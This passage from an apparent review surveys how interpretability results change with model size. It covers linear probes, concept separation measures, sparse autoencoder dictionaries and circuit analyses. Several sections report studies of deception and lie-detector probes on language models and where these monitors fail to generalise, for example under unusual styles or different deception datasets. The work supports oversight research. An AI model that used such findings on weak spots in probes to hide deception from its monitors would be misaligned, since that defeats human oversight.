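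Concepts don't always become easier to read out as models get larger. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) used probes to recover which items the prompt had paired. In the Pythia models, accuracy was close to chance at 160 and 410 million parameters, but varied little from 1 billion upwards, staying between 0.65 and 0.71. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) found that lie detectors were only very slightly better in larger Llama and Qwen models, across sizes from 1 to 8 billion parameters.

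*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) found that deception was no easier to read out from larger models on ordinary test data, and harder on altered data. The study used Gemma 3 models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,000 factual questions under an instruction to be honest and 1,000 under an instruction to give false answers. Linear probes distinguished the two conditions almost perfectly at every size, with AUROC of at least 0.998, which left little room for improvement. The task may also have been too easy, because the probes may have detected the instruction instead of the deception. In 29–41% of the "deceptive" examples, the model answered correctly despite the instruction, and in the two models Kumar checked, the probe flagged those answers as reliably as actual lies. On a different task, *Caught in the Act* (2025) found that deception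 probes scored near chance on 1.5B Qwen models and between 0.8 and 0.9 on 7B to 14B models, according to Kumar's summary.

Kumar then asked the models to answer in eight unusual styles, such as pirate talk and formal academic prose. The same probes averaged 0.65 at 1B, 0.76 at 4B, 0.61 at 12B and 0.49 at 27B. Kumar attributes the drop in the largest model to narrow training data, because probes that also trained on four of the styles reached 0.98 on the other four at both 4B and 27B. But the choice of layer seems to explain more of the recovery. The second experiment used layer 34 of the 27B model instead of layer 27, and at layer 34 even the probes without style training averaged about 0.92, compared with 0.91 at 4B, so the 27B model no longer scored below the 4B model.

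### What else can raise a probe's score

A linear probe has one weight for each entry of the activation vector, which means 4,096 weights for Llama 2 7B and 8,192 for the 70B model. A probe with d weights and a threshold can fit any labelling of d + 1 examples, unless the examples happen to be aligned in certain ways. A probe could fit all of 5,000 randomly labelled examples in Gemma 3 27B, which has 5,376 entries per vector, but not in the 1B model, which has 1,152.

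Testing on new examples removes most of this advantage, unless the same words or names appear in both training and test data, where a probe can memorise them. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed a random-label task to detect this. Each word gets a random label that stays the same in training and testing, so a probe can succeed only by memorising words. Suppose a probe scores 90% on a concept and 70% on random labels in a small model, and 95% and 85% in a large one. The concept score is five points higher in the large model, but the gap between the two scores is 10 points instead of 20.

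In a related control, Bao and colleagues kept the real labels but replaced the weights of Llama 3.1 8B with random ones. Probe AUROC on one topic fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58, so the probes could not have constructed a truth direction without the model's training. They tested only one size, so it remains unclear how much of an increase with size comes from the probe. Wu and Wei's label counts provide more direct evidence. A probe with more weights would normally need more labels, but bringing the error halfway from chance to its lowest value took 8,200 labels in the 0.5B model and only 240 in the 72B model. The probe's extra weights are therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the improvement.

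Another control gives the probe the same number of dimensions in every model. Kumar restricted it to the top k principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. With one component, AUROC was 0.61, 0.66, 0.80 and 0.67 from the smallest model to the largest. With five it was 0.91, 0.98, 0.94 and 0.99. Neither series rises steadily. But this control can lower a large model's score even when the model represents the concept well, if other content varies more and fills the top components. Gurnee and Tegmark also trained probes on principal components, and found that probes using only a few components recovered the order of places and dates much better than the exact values.

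The limit of k neurons in the sparse-probing study is a similar but imperfect control. The number of candidate neurons grows from about 12,000 in the smallest model to about 524,000 in the largest, and Gurnee and colleagues report the best layer for each model, so a larger model has more chances to contain a neuron that happens to match the labels.

A probe can also score higher if its direction is perpendicular to that of an overlapping concept. With the earlier directions for French, (1, 0), and formal tone, (0.6, 0.8), a probe with direction (0.8, −0.6) gives 0.8 for each unit of French and 0 for formality. Marks and Tegmark point out that logistic regression, a common way to train probes, tilts the probe's direction in this way, which avoids interference. In d dimensions, a probe can be perpendicular to up to d − 1 other directions, so more dimensions can improve its score even if the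 concepts overlap as much as before.

Marks and Tegmark also used a probe without this tilt. Its direction is the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones. On new kinds of statements, it did worse than the other probes in the 7B model but about as well in the 13B and 70B models. That would fit a cleaner truth direction in the larger models, with less interference for a probe to avoid.

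Differences in knowledge are harder to rule out. Suppose a model knows a share q of the facts in a test and represents truth perfectly for those, while its activations contain no information about the rest. A probe can then give known false statements a high score, known true statements a low one, and unknown statements something in between. It ranks a false and a true statement wrongly only if both are unknown, and then half the time. Its error is therefore

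½ × (1 − q)².

The error would be 0.18 if the model knew two fifths of the facts and 0.056 if it knew two thirds. These match the errors Wu and Wei measured in the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models. The shares are invented, but they show that greater knowledge could account for the whole improvement on the truth task, with no change in how cleanly the models represent truth. This is plausible because many of the facts are obscure. The error also fell for recognising harmful requests, which requires less factual recall, although larger models may also understand the wording better.

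The place names also fit this explanation. New York City, where most entries are obscure, had by far the lowest scores, and its R² rose by 0.14 between 7B and 70B, compared with 0.03 for the world as a whole. Marks and Tegmark reduced the problem by choosing statements that the models very likely understood. A stricter control would be to question every model first and keep only the statements that all of them judge correctly. The pairings in the Pythia study avoid the problem because the prompt contains the answer.

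Testing a probe on new datasets helps show whether it has found the intended concept or something correlated with it. Transfer improved with model size for simple factual statements in the experiments by Marks and Tegmark and by Bao and colleagues, but not for deception in Kumar's. Kumar trained probes on false answers, deceptive role-play and statements that contradict the model's own beliefs, then tested each probe on the other two datasets. Average AUROC across the six combinations was 0.53 at 1B, 0.55 at 4B, 0.58 at 12B and 0.42 at 27B. In the largest model, the probe trained on false answers scored 0.15 on contradicted beliefs, which means it ranked most pairs of deceptive and honest examples in the wrong order.

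One reason for the difference may be that "deception" covers several concepts with separate directions. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) finds that truth probes transfer between most domains but fail on sycophantic lies, in which a model agrees with a user's false claim. It also finds that the training that turns a model into a chatbot moves sycophantic lies further from other kinds of falsehood. All of Kumar's models had this training, while Wu and Wei used models without it. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that even the truth direction is reliable mainly for facts that a model can recall, and becomes unreliable when judging a statement requires intermediate calculations.

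## Whether larger models keep concepts apart

In a comparison of two Gemma 2 models, the larger one kept concepts apart more clearly. Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more of its internal features between languages than a smaller model does. Each comparison covers only two models, and different measures of separation can give conflicting results even for a single model.

### Overlap between directions

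Two concepts are separate if changing one leaves the other as it was. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) writes this condition as

P(z | ℓ + αm) = P(z | ℓ),

where ℓ is the activation that determines the next token, m is the direction of one concept, α is any strength and z is a different attribute. Adding m must not change the probability of z.

The simplest measure of separation is the cosine between two concept directions, which is their overlap once both have length 1. It is partly arbitrary. A model's score for a token is λ·γ, where λ is the final activation and γ is the token's vector in the output matrix. If we multiply every γ by an invertible matrix A, and every λ by the inverse of A's transpose, the scores stay the same:

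(A⁻ᵀλ)·(Aγ) = λ·γ.

The angles between token vectors change without affecting the model's predictions, so a cosine of 0.6 can become 0.

In 2024, Park, Choe and Veitch proposed the causal inner product to settle which coordinates to use. Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Representations Interact*, give it as

⟨γ, γ′⟩ = γᵀ Σ⁻¹ γ′,

where Σ is the covariance of the token vectors across the vocabulary. This rescales the space so that token vectors vary equally in all directions. Concepts that can change independently should then be roughly perpendicular.

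The two measures disagree about the earlier directions for French, (1, 0), and formal tone, (0.6, 0.8). Suppose each token's vector is a sum of these two directions, with strengths that vary independently across the vocabulary and have variance 1. The cosine is 0.6, which suggests substantial entanglement. The covariance matrix has rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64), and its inverse has rows (1, −0.75) and (−0.75, 2.125). The causal inner product is therefore

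1 × 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0,

which suggests perfect separation.

Each measure correctly describes the effect of a different intervention. Adding the French direction, (1, 0), to the final activation raises the score for French by 1 and the score for formality by 0.6. Adding (1, −0.75) also raises the score for French by 1 but leaves formality unchanged, so the concepts can be changed separately.

In this example, the causal inner product depends only on how the concepts correlate across the vocabulary. If French and formality had a correlation of 0.3 across tokens, their overlap would have size 0.3 whatever the angle between their directions. With more concepts than dimensions, no inner product can make them all perpendicular, so the lower bound on average overlap from the section on the argument from room still applies.

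Comparing cosines across model sizes can also mislead, because random directions overlap less in wider models. If the average cosine between concepts were 0.05 at width 512 and 0.02 at width 8,192, the wider model's concepts would overlap more relative to chance despite its lower average, since chance alone gives about 0.044 and 0.011.

### What remains after a concept is removed

Researchers can also measure separation by removing a concept's subspace from the activations and testing what a classifier can still predict. Naowarat and colleagues did this for gender and profession in BERT, an older Google language model, using biographies labelled with two genders and 28 professions. They located each subspace with several methods, including logistic regression and LEACE, which is designed to erase a concept so that linear classifiers can't recover it. All figures are percentages.

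| Subspace | Method | Retention (high is good) | Leakage (low is good) | Purity (high is good) | Interference (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Logistic regression | 99.3 | 98.7 | 70.0 | 25.5 |
| Gender | LEACE | 99.3 | 58.6 | 70.0 | 26.5 |
| Gender | Reference for a perfect score | 99.1 | 53.5 | 70.0 | 25.3 |
| Profession | Logistic regression | 77.7 | 63.8 | 13.5 | 0.8 |
| Profession | LEACE | 76.0 | 30.0 | 26.6 | 15.1 |
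| Profession | Reference for a perfect score | 74.7 | 30.0 | 46.5 | 0.9 |

Both methods find a direction that predicts gender almost perfectly. But after the logistic regression direction is removed, a new classifier still predicts gender with 98.7% accuracy, because BERT stores the information redundantly. A researcher who looked only at retention might mistake this direction for the only one that encodes gender.

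Low interference is not enough if the removal is incomplete, as the results for profession show. Removing the logistic-regression subspace doesn't make gender harder to predict, but it leaves much of the information about profession in place. LEACE removes all of the profession information that a linear classifier could use, but it raises the error rate for gender from 0.9% to 15.1%. Removing gender with LEACE, however, hardly affects profession. The gender subspace has only one dimension, so it can overlap less with other subspaces.

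Naowarat and colleagues warn that these scores aren't directly comparable across models. A model that barely represents profession will seem to keep it out of the gender subspace. Suppose always guessing the most common profession gives an error rate of 70%, while predicting profession from the full activations gives 60% for a small model and 25% for a large one. If purity is 65% in both, the small model has half of the possible separation, (65 − 60)/(70 − 60), and the large one has 89%, (65 − 25)/(70 − 25).

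### Changing one attribute of an entity

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether one attribute of an entity can be changed without changing the others. Its dataset covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. For example, as the model processes "Paris is in the continent of", the researcher replaces part of its activation for "Paris" with the corresponding part for "Tokyo". If that part represents only the continent, the answer should change from Europe to Asia, while the same replacement in "People in Paris speak" should leave the answer as French.

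Cause is the share of attempts in which the chosen attribute takes the new value. Iso is the share of tests on the other attributes in which the original answer survives, averaged over those attributes. The combined score is

Disentangle = ½ (Cause + Iso).

The evaluation generally uses questions that the model answers correctly without intervention. An intervention that changes nothing therefore has an Iso of 100% and a Cause near zero, for a combined score of about 50%. Most of the scores for Llama 2 7B, the only model Huang and colleagues tested, are not far from that. On entities not used to fit the method, sparse autoencoders scored 48.6% and replacing the whole activation 40.5%. Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), which learns a subspace by training on such replacements, scored 56.5%. The best method, MDAS, also penalises changes to the other attributes during this search, and scored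 60.1%. (Steerling, discussed in the section on models trained to be interpretable, uses an independence loss to encourage separation in the model itself.)

The choice of method affects which attributes look entangled. With DAS, intervening on a city's continent changed its time zone 62% of the time. MDAS separated the two much better, so some of the apparent entanglement came from DAS. But no supervised method could cleanly separate country from language, or latitude from longitude. Because these methods have different training objectives, their shared failure makes it more likely that this entanglement is in the model.

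Some of this entanglement may reflect correct reasoning. If Paris were in Japan, it would also be in Asia, so a model that updates the continent after a change of country is consistent. RAVEL counts the update as a failure of isolation. If larger models draw such inferences more reliably, their Iso scores could fall even as their concepts become better separated.

Comparisons between model sizes would also have to settle how many dimensions to replace and in which layer. Larger subspaces generally give a higher Cause and a lower Iso. Naowarat and colleagues found a similar trade-off in HuBERT, a speech model, when they enlarged the subspace for speaker identity from 40 to 500 dimensions. Leakage fell from 39.7% to 6.9%, but purity also fell, from 89.0% to 30.2%. MDAS did well with 4% of the dimensions, which is 164 at width 4,096 and 328 at width 8,192. It isn't obvious whether a fair comparison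 would keep the percentage or the number constant. Iso also varied by layer, rising for a city's country from 0.5 at layer 8 of Llama 2 7B to 0.8 at layer 16. Since larger models usually have more layers, testing every model at layer 8 could compare them at different stages of the same process.

### Countries inside two Gemma 2 models

*Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) compares Gemma 2 models with 2 and 27 billion parameters on puzzles that require an unstated intermediate step. A prompt might read "Toronto, Ottawa. Sydney, Canberra. Mumbai, New Delhi. Shanghai," and the correct continuation is "Beijing". The model must infer from the examples that it should name the capital of the city's country, although no country appears in the prompt. Other puzzles start from universities or landmarks, or require the country's telephone code. They cover more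 than 40 countries.

To test whether the 27B model represents the country as an intermediate step, the researchers patched attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block. Suppose one prompt pairs universities with telephone codes and ends with EPFL, a Swiss university, while another pairs cities with capitals and ends with Birmingham. The researchers copy the output of a pair of heads from the first prompt into the second, at the last token. If those heads represent "Switzerland" independently of the puzzle, the answer should change from London to Bern. Bern isn't the answer to either prompt, so copying a finished answer can't produce it. The model also gave almost no probability to capitals in the telephone-code puzzles, so the heads are unlikely to have carried "Bern" already.

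The paper scores each patch by

(Δ − Δ′) / Δ,

where Δ is the average lead of the original answer over the target answer before patching, and Δ′ is the lead afterwards. A score of 0 means no effect, 1 means a tie and anything above 1 means that the target is ahead. A few heads accounted for most of the effect, especially heads 30 and 31 in layer 24. In the experiment from universities and telephone codes to cities and capitals, patching this pair put the target answer among the model's top ten at least 73% of the time, and first more than 40% of the time. Before patching, its rank was typically in the hundreds or thousands. In four other experiments, patching this pair, in some cases together with two heads in layer 35, put the target in the top ten 59–69% of the time. Each experiment used at least 100 prompts.

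A second measure is the cosine similarity between the heads' outputs. The researchers took 120 prompts whose intermediate country was either Italy or Spain, ten for each combination of country, starting type and answer type. Outputs for the same country were similar across puzzle types, and much more similar than outputs for different countries. As the number of examples in the prompt grew, the similarity between outputs for different countries fell towards 0.2.

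Separation on this measure didn't guarantee that the model used the country. With very few examples, the cosines already partly distinguished countries, but patching had little effect. With two examples, the target answer ranked around 1,000th or worse in 30% of cases after the patch. Deeper heads, which represent the type of answer required, turn the country into a capital or a telephone code.

The 2B model has a weaker and noisier version of this mechanism. With 20 examples, its accuracy ranged from 23% for landmarks and telephone codes to 72% for cities and capitals. The researchers ran one of the patching experiments on it and again found a few influential heads, but with much lower scores. The cosines of the two strongest pairs distinguished countries less clearly. The researchers conjecture that larger models, if well trained, have more specialised components for handling concepts.

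The comparison shows that these two models differ on this task, but it can't show whether separation improves steadily, jumps at some size or levels off before 27B. It also can't isolate the effect of parameter count from other differences between the models, such as the amount of training text.

Gaps in the 2B model's knowledge are a likely alternative explanation. The model correctly answered 57.5% of the puzzles that go from a university to a telephone code and 71.7% of those that go from a city to a capital. If it identified the university's country in 57.5% of cases and could name the capital in 71.7% of those cases, even a perfect patch would work only 41% of the time. The true limit may be higher, because the model can know the country without knowing its telephone code.

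Results within the 27B model also suggest that separation depends on more than size. Its accuracy on puzzles about companies, their products and their founders was between 73.5% and 88.6%, lower than on the geography puzzles. The individual heads separated the companies less clearly than they had separated countries, and the patches worked somewhat less well. The mechanism also weakened when the prompt contained fewer examples. In both cases, poorer performance went with poorer separation. Comparing the two models only on puzzles that both solve would show how much of the difference between them remains.

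### Features shared between languages

Overlap can also be useful. A model that represents "small", "petit" and "小" in the same way can apply what it learned in one language to the others. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), published in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, measures the extent of this sharing. The researchers translated paragraphs on many topics between English, French and Chinese and recorded which features were active anywhere in each version. The features came from a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder and approximates a model's feed-forward blocks.

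For each pair of translations, Anthropic's researchers divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in at least one. If each version activates 60 features and 40 are the same, the score is 40/80, or 0.5. They used unrelated paragraphs as a baseline, since some features are active in almost any text. Sharing was highest in the middle layers and low near the input and output. Translations shared more features in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in the smaller model, with a notable increase for English–Chinese and French–Chinese, which don't share an alphabet. According to Anthropic, the proportion of shared features was more than twice as high as in the smaller model.

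This is again a comparison of two models, and the result depends on the feature dictionaries. A dictionary with one entry for "small" will show more sharing than one with a separate entry for each language, even if the underlying activations are the same. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (Harrasse, Draye and colleagues, 2025) also found highly similar features across languages, with language-specific processing in later layers. That study varied the mixture of languages in the training data, so its result supports the existence of shared features but doesn't show that larger models have more of them.

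Sharing counts as abstraction if the shared features represent something the texts have in common and the model can still change what differs. The Anthropic researchers tested this on prompts for the opposite of "small" in the three languages. Replacing the features for "antonym" with those for "synonym" produced a synonym in the language of the prompt, even though the replacement features came from an English text. Replacing the features for "small" with those for "hot" also worked in every language, and replacing the language features changed the language of the answer while preserving its meaning. The operation, the word it applied to and the language could therefore be edited independently, at least on these prompts. But the synonym intervention needed six times the features' normal strength, so it may not reflect how the model usually behaves.

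The separation was also incomplete. Of the 27 features in the shared parts of the circuit, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were important enough to appear in all three simplified circuit diagrams. The shared features for "large" also had stronger direct effects on English words than on French or Chinese ones, which makes English a kind of default.

Marinov and colleagues used the causal inner product to compare directions between languages. They took four Germanic and four Romance languages and estimated a direction for each of the 28 pairs from translated words. Directions that share a language overlap automatically. If English, French and Spanish had perpendicular vectors of equal length, "English to French" and "English to Spanish" would still have a cosine of 0.5. Most directions with no language in common were nearly perpendicular to each other in Qwen3 4B, Mistral 7B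 and Llama 3 8B.

Near-perpendicular directions can arise by chance in a wide model, so Marinov and colleagues concentrated on the directions that overlapped, and found that the overlaps followed linguistic similarity. For example, the direction for "Italian to Portuguese" partly distinguished French texts from Spanish ones. Contrasts involving German also overlapped with capitalisation, probably because German capitalises all nouns. The Romance overlap could reflect useful knowledge about related languages, but the overlap with capitalisation looks more like entanglement, since one can write German without capitals and English with them. Whether an overlap is a problem also depends on the purpose. A safety filter developed in English should work in Spanish too, but someone who wants to change the model's behaviour only in Spanish would consider the same transfer a side effect (see the section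 on steering).

### Evidence from more than two sizes

RAVEL covers one model, Marinov and colleagues tested one size from each family, and the Gemma and Claude comparisons involve two models each, so none of them can show how separation changes across a family. Two studies from the previous section cover more sizes but measure separation only indirectly. Marks and Tegmark's plots suggest that only the largest Llama 2 model separates truth from narrower properties. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that as Pythia models grow, rare features gain dedicated neurons, which would make a concept easier to isolate, and broad features split, which would leave a researcher with more parts to find.

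To test this directly, researchers could apply RAVEL to every model size in one family, using only questions that all the models answer correctly. They would need to search for the best layer in each model, try both a fixed number and a fixed share of dimensions, and report Cause and Iso separately. They should also separate results for closely related attributes, such as country and language, from those for less related ones, such as language and continent. If only the less related attributes became easier to separate with scale, greater width would be a more likely explanation than crisper concepts.

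## How large an explanation grows with the model

Even if a model represents its concepts separately, a full explanation of the model may be too long to use. Researchers at OpenAI found that larger models need larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error. In the Pythia family, larger models use more components for the same task, although the algorithm changes little. Explanations of single neurons also scored worse in larger language models. Some of these results may be due more to the interpretability tools than to the models.

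### Dictionaries

A sparse autoencoder's dictionary has n entries, of which k are active on any one token. Explaining a single activation requires reading those k entries, while labeling the whole dictionary requires reading all n.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, set k directly by keeping only the k strongest entries on each token. They trained dictionaries on GPT-2 small and on a series of models of increasing size that share GPT-4's architecture and training set-up, up to GPT-4 itself. Their error measure is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for one that always predicts the average activation. For GPT-4 they fitted

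error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k).

The second term is a floor that no number of entries removes. If k is 32, the formula reduces to the basic form of a scaling law:

error = 0.20 + 1.49 × n^(−0.163).

It gives the following errors for two values of k.

| Entries in the dictionary (n) | Error, k = 32 | Error, k = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
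| 1,048,576 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 16,777,216 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Unlimited | 0.20 | 0.18 |

With k = 32, halving the distance to the floor takes about 71 times as many entries. The training text needed for GPT-4 dictionaries grew roughly as n^0.65, where n is the number of entries, so that increase requires about 16 times as many tokens. Each token also takes about 71 times as much computation, so the whole run takes about 1,100 times as much. The row for 16 million entries is an extrapolation, because Gao and colleagues didn't have enough compute to train their largest dictionary to convergence.

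This formula describes dictionaries of different sizes for one model. To see the effect of model size, Gao and colleagues held k at 32 and compared the models in the GPT-4 series. Larger models needed more entries to reach the same error, and their exponent was worse, so adding entries reduced the error less. Gao and colleagues plotted these results but gave no formula for how many entries a model of a given size needs.

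If a larger model has a worse exponent, the ratio of its dictionary size to a small model's grows as the target error falls. Suppose the error above the floor with n dictionary entries is n^(−0.20) in the small model and n^(−0.16) in the large one. Reducing it to 0.1 takes 100,000 entries in the small model and 1.8 million in the large one, or 18 times as many. Reducing it to 0.05 takes 3.2 million and 135 million, or 42 times as many.

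Holding k constant may exaggerate the problem. If larger models represent more concepts on each token, 32 entries leave more of them out, however large the dictionary is. In the table, raising k from 32 to 128 reduces the error more than making the dictionary eight times as large. If k grew with the model, the dictionary might grow more slowly, but each token's explanation would be longer.

The worse exponent could also mean that sparse dictionaries suit larger models less well. Gao and colleagues suspect that activations mix components with different amounts of structure, and that less structured components have worse exponents. To test the extreme case, they trained dictionaries on random noise with as many dimensions as GPT-2 small's activations. The exponent was −0.04, compared with about −0.26 for the real activations. Their comparison of models can't show whether larger models contain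 more unstructured activity or just more rare concepts, which a big enough dictionary would capture.

A reconstruction that scores well can still lose much of what a model does. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the output of their 16-million-entry dictionary, the model's loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. By an older measure, the same dictionary preserves 98.2% of the performance. That measure compares the loss with what it would be if all the activations were set to zero, which damages the model so much that even poor reconstructions score well.

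The entries were also harder to interpret in the larger model. Most GPT-2 small entries seemed interpretable to Gao and colleagues, but many GPT-4 entries still responded to text that didn't fit a single concept. Some stood for complex ideas, such as algebraic rings, or for the same concept in several languages. Gao and colleagues think better methods, more entries and more training might solve the problem. Their quality measures generally improved with dictionary size, which supports this view.

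Other early difficulties came from the training method. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained a dictionary of 34 million entries on Claude 3 Sonnet, but according to Gao and colleagues only 12 million were alive. Both groups count an entry as dead if it hasn't been active in 10 million tokens. Gao and colleagues reduced the dead share to 7% in their largest dictionary, mainly by changing the starting weights and adding a training term that puts dead entries back to use. So the analysed model's size didn't make the waste unavoidable. Under this definition, though, an entry for a person mentioned in only one text per 50 million tokens would usually count as dead, even if it worked perfectly.

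Researchers outside the large companies can now use ready-made dictionaries to compare several sizes of one model family. In 2025, McDougall and colleagues at Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a suite of dictionaries for the Gemma 3 models. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) used it to test whether the automatically written labels of dictionary entries still hold when a text changes language, script or wording. The main pattern of results was the same at 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters. All three models had dictionaries of 16,384 entries, or about 14 per activation dimension in the 1B model but only 3 in the 27B model. Using the same dictionary size makes labels convenient to compare, but the dictionaries probably cover less of the larger model.

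The type of dictionary matters too. *Gemma Scope* (2024), the report on the earlier suite for Gemma 2, found that transcoders, which approximate feed-forward blocks, damaged a 2B model's predictions more than autoencoders with the same number of active entries did. It lists poor scaling to larger models, differences in architecture and errors in the code as possible reasons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), which covers Gemma 3 from 1 to 27 billion parameters and Qwen 3 from 1.7 to 14 billion, argues that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise". If this is right, part of a transcoder's dictionary repeats neurons the model already had.

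### Circuits

A circuit covers only one task, unlike a dictionary, which is meant to cover everything a model represents. A circuit could therefore stay short in a large model if the task uses few components. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind. They studied how the model answers multiple-choice questions, specifically how it gets from the text of the right answer to its letter (A, B, C or D).

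Lieberum and colleagues first calculated how much each component's output directly raised the score of the correct letter relative to the other three. Chinchilla has 80 layers, each with 64 attention heads and one feed-forward block, for a total of 5,200 components. Only 45 of them, 32 heads and 13 feed-forward blocks, accounted for 80% of the total positive effect. The researchers then copied the outputs of all 45 from a prompt with a different correct answer. This recovered most of the model's accuracy on the new answer, so the 45 components carry most of the information about which letter to choose.

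The most interesting of these were the "correct letter" heads. An attention head compares a query vector at the current token with a key vector at each earlier token, and takes most of its information from the tokens whose keys match best. In a correct letter head, the query at the end of the prompt matches the key at the correct letter, and the head passes that letter to the output. Lieberum and colleagues could reduce the queries and keys to three dimensions without hurting performance. They guessed that those dimensions encode something like "Nth item in a list".

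To test the guess, they changed the prompts. Using new separators between the answers or removing the introductory sentence made no significant difference. But when random capital letters replaced A, B, C and D, the three-dimensional version recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the digits 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did poorly and the heads seemed to contribute nothing. The heads therefore respond partly to position in a list and partly to the particular letters. The explanation meets the standard for the fifth of the six kinds of claim that Shi and colleagues distinguish, because interventions have the expected effect, but only partly meets the sixth, which requires it to predict new cases.

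The 45 components also cover only the final steps of the circuit. Lieberum and colleagues did not study how Chinchilla identifies the correct answer. They counted each feed-forward block as one component, although it contains many neurons that may do different things. Their diagram of the earlier steps includes connections they had not confirmed.

Some of the difficulty may come from the method. Changing one component can cause later ones to compensate, which hides its importance. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, and Lieberum and colleagues couldn't satisfactorily explain why. But the feature itself may also be messy. Training text probably contains many more lists labelled ABCD than XPBG, so the model may have learned a mechanism that works best for ABCD.

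The study can't show whether the circuit grew with the model, because smaller Chinchilla models couldn't do the task. On a standard test where guessing gives 25%, the 70B model chose the right letter on 68% of questions, the 7B model on 26% and the 1B model on 25%. The 7B model reached 32% when it was scored on the text of the answers instead, which suggests that it contained some of the relevant knowledge but couldn't connect it to a letter.

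Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* by choosing tasks that small models can learn. They looked for circuits in Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. One task was to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The other three were to choose a pronoun that fits a name, a year that comes after a given year, and a verb that agrees with its subject. All but the smallest model tended to perform about equally well by the end of training, so differences between their circuits are unlikely to come from differences in ability.

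On the task with the two names, the models used much the same algorithm. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others use this information to steer attention away from "John", and a third group copies "Mary" to the output. Tigges and colleagues measured how much of each step depended on the expected heads in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The share was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that produce the final answer. The circuits had small differences. For example, the 160M model's circuit lacked one type of head for detecting duplicates.

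The number of components nevertheless rose with model size. For each task, Tigges and colleagues searched for the smallest circuit that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance. The correlation between model size and the number of components was 0.9 for years, 0.72 for names and for verbs, and 0.6 for pronouns. Only the correlation for years is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, because with the six Pythia sizes in this range a correlation has to exceed about 0.81.

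A circuit can also gain components while shrinking as a share of the model. Pythia 160M has 156 attention heads and feed-forward blocks in total, and the 2.8B model has 1,056. If the circuit grew from 30 components to 100, it would fall from 19% of the model's components to 9%. A researcher who has to understand every component would care about the count, and one who wants to know how localised the task is would care about the share.

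Redundancy may explain how circuits grow while the algorithm stays the same. If two heads in a small model each do half of the copying, a circuit needs both to reach 80%. If six heads in a large model each do a sixth, it needs five. The list of components gets longer, but a description like "these heads copy the name" stays the same length. Individual heads could also change roles without affecting the algorithm. In the 160M model, one head stopped copying names during training and others took over. In larger models, the set of components tended to be more stable.

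For simple tasks, what researchers learn about an algorithm in a small model may carry over to a larger one, even if they have to find the components again. Tigges and colleagues caution that harder tasks, which small models can't solve, may allow more varied algorithms. A circuit's size also depends on what counts as a component. Anthropic's circuits for Claude 3.5 Haiku use dictionary features instead of whole attention heads, so a finer dictionary can make a circuit larger even when the model stays the same. Researchers also seek smaller circuits by training models with most of their weights at zero (see the section on models trained to be interpretable).

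### Neurons and other single units

The most direct way to explain a model is to describe each of its units separately, so the explanation gets longer with every unit added. The explanation helps only if the descriptions are accurate, and their accuracy fell as language models got larger.

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, gave GPT-4 texts that strongly activated a neuron and had it write a short explanation, such as "words about sport". Using only this explanation, GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activation on each token of other texts. The score is essentially the correlation between predicted and actual activations, where 1 means perfect prediction.

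Most explanations scored poorly. OpenAI reports that just over 1,000 of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons, or about one in 300, had an explanation that scored at least 0.8. The method worked worse on larger models, possibly because later layers are harder to explain. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) write in the course notes *Automated Interpretability* that scores "plummet" as the analysed model grows and also fall with depth within a model. Larger models usually have more layers, so this effect of depth alone can lower the average score across a model's neurons.

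There is good evidence that the method is partly responsible. A neuron that responds to several unrelated concepts has no accurate short description, even if each concept is clear. So Bills and colleagues also searched for directions that GPT-4 could explain well, adjusting each direction to raise its score. Atkinson and Feucht report that in one layer these directions averaged 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the neurons. This shows that the layer contains directions with simple descriptions, but not that the model uses them, since the search selected them for being easy to describe.

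High scores can also be misleading. Gao and colleagues describe a neuron that responds to "stop" at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". The explanation "the word stop" scores well because it covers every case where the neuron is active, even though it wrongly predicts activity in many others. They expect this kind of error to get worse as dictionary entries become more specific. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the GPT-2 XL explanations more strictly and found high error rates even among the most confident ones. Interventions on the neurons gave little or no evidence that they played the claimed role in the model's behaviour.

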